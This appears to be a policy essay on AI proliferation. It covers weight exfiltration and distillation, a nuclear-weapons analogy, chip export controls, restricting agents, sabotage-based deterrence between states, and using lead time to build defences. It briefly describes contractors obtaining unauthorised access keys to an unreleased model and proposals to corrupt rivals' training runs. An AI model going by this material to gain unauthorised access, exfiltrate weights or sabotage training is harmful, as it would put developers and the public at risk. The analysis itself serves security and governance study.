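$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

If outbound transfers were limited to one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. A 50-kilobyte description of a training method would take a twentieth of a second. Someone could also memorize the method or put it in a document that looks harmless. Aschenbrenner cites the US indictment of a Google employee who allegedly pasted AI code into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account.

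As agents learn to do a training team's work, more of a laboratory's know-how will be in its model weights and less will exist only in people's heads. The laboratory could then guard this knowledge more tightly than it could by trying to keep its staff. But a single theft could give a rival what it would once have had to hire many people to learn.

Thieves don't always need a model's weights to copy its capabilities. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a software flaw to obtain a key to its models, which gave them access to the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody got the weights. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the use that would worry him most is distillation, which means training another model on the outputs.

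Anthropic expects stealing model weights to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to exploit a model through ordinary access. It has promised "moonshot R&D for security" before its models can fully automate research. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says that good security would not stop a company from misusing its own power or losing control of its own models.

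### The nuclear precedent

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb using only public sources. When they described an experiment they wanted to run, the laboratory's experts told them the likely result. By 1967 they had a credible design for a plutonium implosion bomb, the more difficult of the two types that the United States used in 1945. Livermore called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

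The experiment suggests that secrecy about the basic design was already giving little protection. It doesn't show that the physicists could have built the bomb. Nobody asked them to produce plutonium or machine the parts, and they got their test results without having to run the tests. An AI developer trying to catch up has to run its own experiments, and each one uses compute.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi put more weight on skill in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). After interviewing weapons designers and studying the history of several national programmes, they concluded that documents alone aren't enough, because designers learn much of their judgement from practice and from one another. They argued that if everyone stopped designing bombs, the skill could fade, and a later generation would have to recover much of it. The Soviet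 Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from its spies but didn't test a copy until 1949. It also had to find uranium and build reactors in those years, so the delay doesn't show how much the missing skill mattered.

The two accounts point to different controls for AI. If public information is enough to design a frontier model, governments should concentrate on chips, the counterpart of plutonium. If skill is the barrier, an agent that has it removes the obstacle that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and governments should worry about who can use the agent. AI developers' experience so far partly supports both accounts, because skill saves a lot of compute, but agents can already supply much of that skill, at least on small runs.

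Aschenbrenner takes a different lesson from the 1940s. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same property and got it wrong. With no published result to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive mistake. Some historians give the error less weight, because German officials also thought that pure enough graphite would cost too much.

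An agent could easily give up on an idea that works, as Walther Bothe did when he wrongly ruled out graphite as a reactor moderator, and as Claude Fable 5.1 did with SDPO. A laboratory therefore protects an idea best by hiding that it works, which is hard to do while selling a model that depends on it.

### Where chips differ from fissile material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. The comparison is useful in some ways because both are physical goods with complicated supply chains that few companies or states can reproduce, and a large stock of either is hard to hide.

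Anyone with a copy of a model can make as many further copies as they like, whereas someone who steals a nuclear bomb needs more plutonium to make another. A scarce resource is therefore needed only once, to train the model, and a single leak or release can then give the result to everyone.

Using a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes if each is stored in half a byte. Two machines with eight H200 chips each have enough memory to run it. A training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 160,000 H100s for three months. A control strict enough to stop that training run could easily fail to block 16 chips.

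AI chips are also widely used. The run would need less than 1% of the computing power in the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and the rest serve ordinary customers. The cluster could train another model as soon as it finished, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. Developers can also rent chips in another country without moving them across a border. Renting makes evasion easier, but it also gives governments another way to intervene, because a cloud company can cut off a customer after the work has begun.

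The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that the compute a follower needs keeps falling. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that the bomb project would have failed if a few nuclear properties had differed by a factor of two. Those properties are fixed, but according to an estimate Kembery cites, better methods halve the compute a language model needs for a given performance about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 13 months. A compute limit based on today's requirements would therefore be too loose within a year or two.

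### Controlling chips

Each alternative to secrecy has its own weak point. The table shows the finding that would do most to undermine each strategy.

| Strategy | Finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Keeping methods secret | Followers' agents regularly find equally good methods |
| Guarding weights | Open-weight models match the guarded ones within weeks |
| Controlling chips | A run small enough to escape the controls produces a dangerous model |
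| Restricting access to agents | An open-weight agent can manage a frontier-scale run |
| Agreements between states | A state can train a frontier model without others noticing |
| Using the delay to build defences | Attackers keep the advantage even after defenders have had the model for months |
| Adapting to open release | A released model makes a catastrophic attack easy before any defence exists |

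Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers of advanced chips to get a license that names the buyer, and buyers to report any resale. Inspectors would visit data centers, where tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still in place, and satellites would search for undeclared sites. Chips could also carry software that reports their location.

They support this plan with a correlation of over 95% between models' training compute and their benchmark scores. This is good evidence that compute matters, but it doesn't mean a follower needs as much compute as the leader did. Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the frontier with a small fraction of the world's chips.

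Legal thresholds have the same problem. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At Kembery's rate of progress, a developer that needs ten times that amount today would get the same performance from 10²⁵ FLOP in

$$8.4 \times \log_2 10 \approx 28 \text{ months}$$

European regulators can lower the threshold, or designate a model for other reasons, but a lower threshold would also cover many more harmless models.

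Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objects that these laws assume capability comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. He cites reports that such runs were giving disappointing results. That part of his argument looks weaker now that OpenAI's pretraining losses are falling much faster than before. But he was right that developers can also make large gains in other ways, as Moonshot did by giving K3 more post-training. He recommends that regulators monitor data, new methods and the compute used to run models, in addition to pretraining.

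*How powerful AI gets cheap* argues that any monopoly on powerful AI is temporary. Falling costs support this claim for any fixed level of capability, though a follower with a small budget may need years to reach it. Chip controls can lengthen the delay. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to use them against terrorists and small pariah states, which would have to wait longest. The controls help only until someone releases an equally capable model that these groups can download.

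### Restricting agents and reaching agreements

Restricting what an agent will do for other developers, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, would matter most if only closed models could manage a training run on thousands of chips. That may be true now, but the release of a single capable open model could change it.

Restrictions can also encourage the development of the models they are meant to guard against. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, observes that the June export order showed America's allies how suddenly they could lose access to a frontier model. RUSI expects this to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open ones. A British group that includes BAE Systems has announced what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. These efforts have other causes too, and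 some began before the order, but each one creates another team that knows how to train models.

Withholding models is also expensive. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay costs them a lot. Companies may accept this for a model as worrying as Mythos, but probably not for every release.

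Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other's AI development by threatening sabotage, from corrupting a training run to attacking a data center. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reject a voluntary moratorium between states because no state could be sure that its rivals weren't continuing in secret. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI, because China could see the site from space and wouldn't wait for it to succeed.

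Both a treaty and a threat of sabotage require each side to know roughly what the other is doing. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to put laboratories behind military-grade security. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict with an AI inspector that could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project kept to the rules, without revealing its methods. They call the idea speculative, and each side would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

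Agents would make violations harder to detect by reducing the number of people who know about them. A project that needs a thousand engineers has a thousand people who might talk or whose phones a spy might hack. If agents did most of the work, a few dozen people might be enough. The chips and power supply for a frontier-scale run would still be visible, but those for post-training an open-weight model on a small cluster might not be. An agreement is therefore most credible for the largest runs.

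### Using the delay to prepare

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use a delay for defence. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to organisations that defend important software, which could then look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. About 200 organisations received it before the public release of Fable 5, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, so the defenders' head start was at most seven months.

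Their real advantage may have been smaller. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought smaller open models could already do much of what Mythos could, and cited research by the security firm AISLE on several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a flaw is only part of an attack, and even Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models at turning known flaws into working attacks. They probably did have a head start, though a shorter one for simple flaws than for difficult ones.

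Seven months isn't long compared with what some defences need. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. They also want companies to tell their governments quickly about dangerous capabilities that emerge inside the laboratory, because government testers usually see a model only when the company is about to release it. The useful delay is

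$$\text{time to prepare} = \text{lag} - \text{time before disclosure}$$

If followers catch up ten months after a laboratory first has a capability, and the laboratory keeps it secret for the first four months, defenders have six months to prepare. Telling defenders earlier would give them more time without slowing anyone's research, but it would also alert rivals if the disclosure became public.

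RUSI worries that attention to the newest models distracts from ordinary security, such as better authentication and resistance to phishing. It notes that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with its own software built around it, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Restricting Mythos wouldn't have stopped that operation. Basic security improvements help against every attacker, including those with older models, and don't depend on guessing how long a secret will last.

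Some people would stop trying to restrict models. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the view that the United States should keep releasing the weights of advanced models because AI helps defenders more than attackers, but they consider it neither credible nor coherent as a security policy. Clymer and colleagues grant that wider access can strengthen defences, spread AI's benefits and reduce the concentration of power, and they don't know whether attack or defence will have the advantage. But once models can improve rapidly to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, they want caution until society has shown that it can withstand the attacks.

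The case for secrecy probably differs between fields. A software company can use the same model as its attackers to find a flaw, then fix it for everyone who installs the update. A country that learns how someone might make a new pathogen still has to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. So open release is easier to defend for a model good at hacking than for one good at designing pathogens, but many general models will be good at both. A developer can remove some dangerous skills before release, as Moonshot says it did with hacking data for K3.1 Pro, but outsiders with the weights, some chips and a good training agent could try to put them back.
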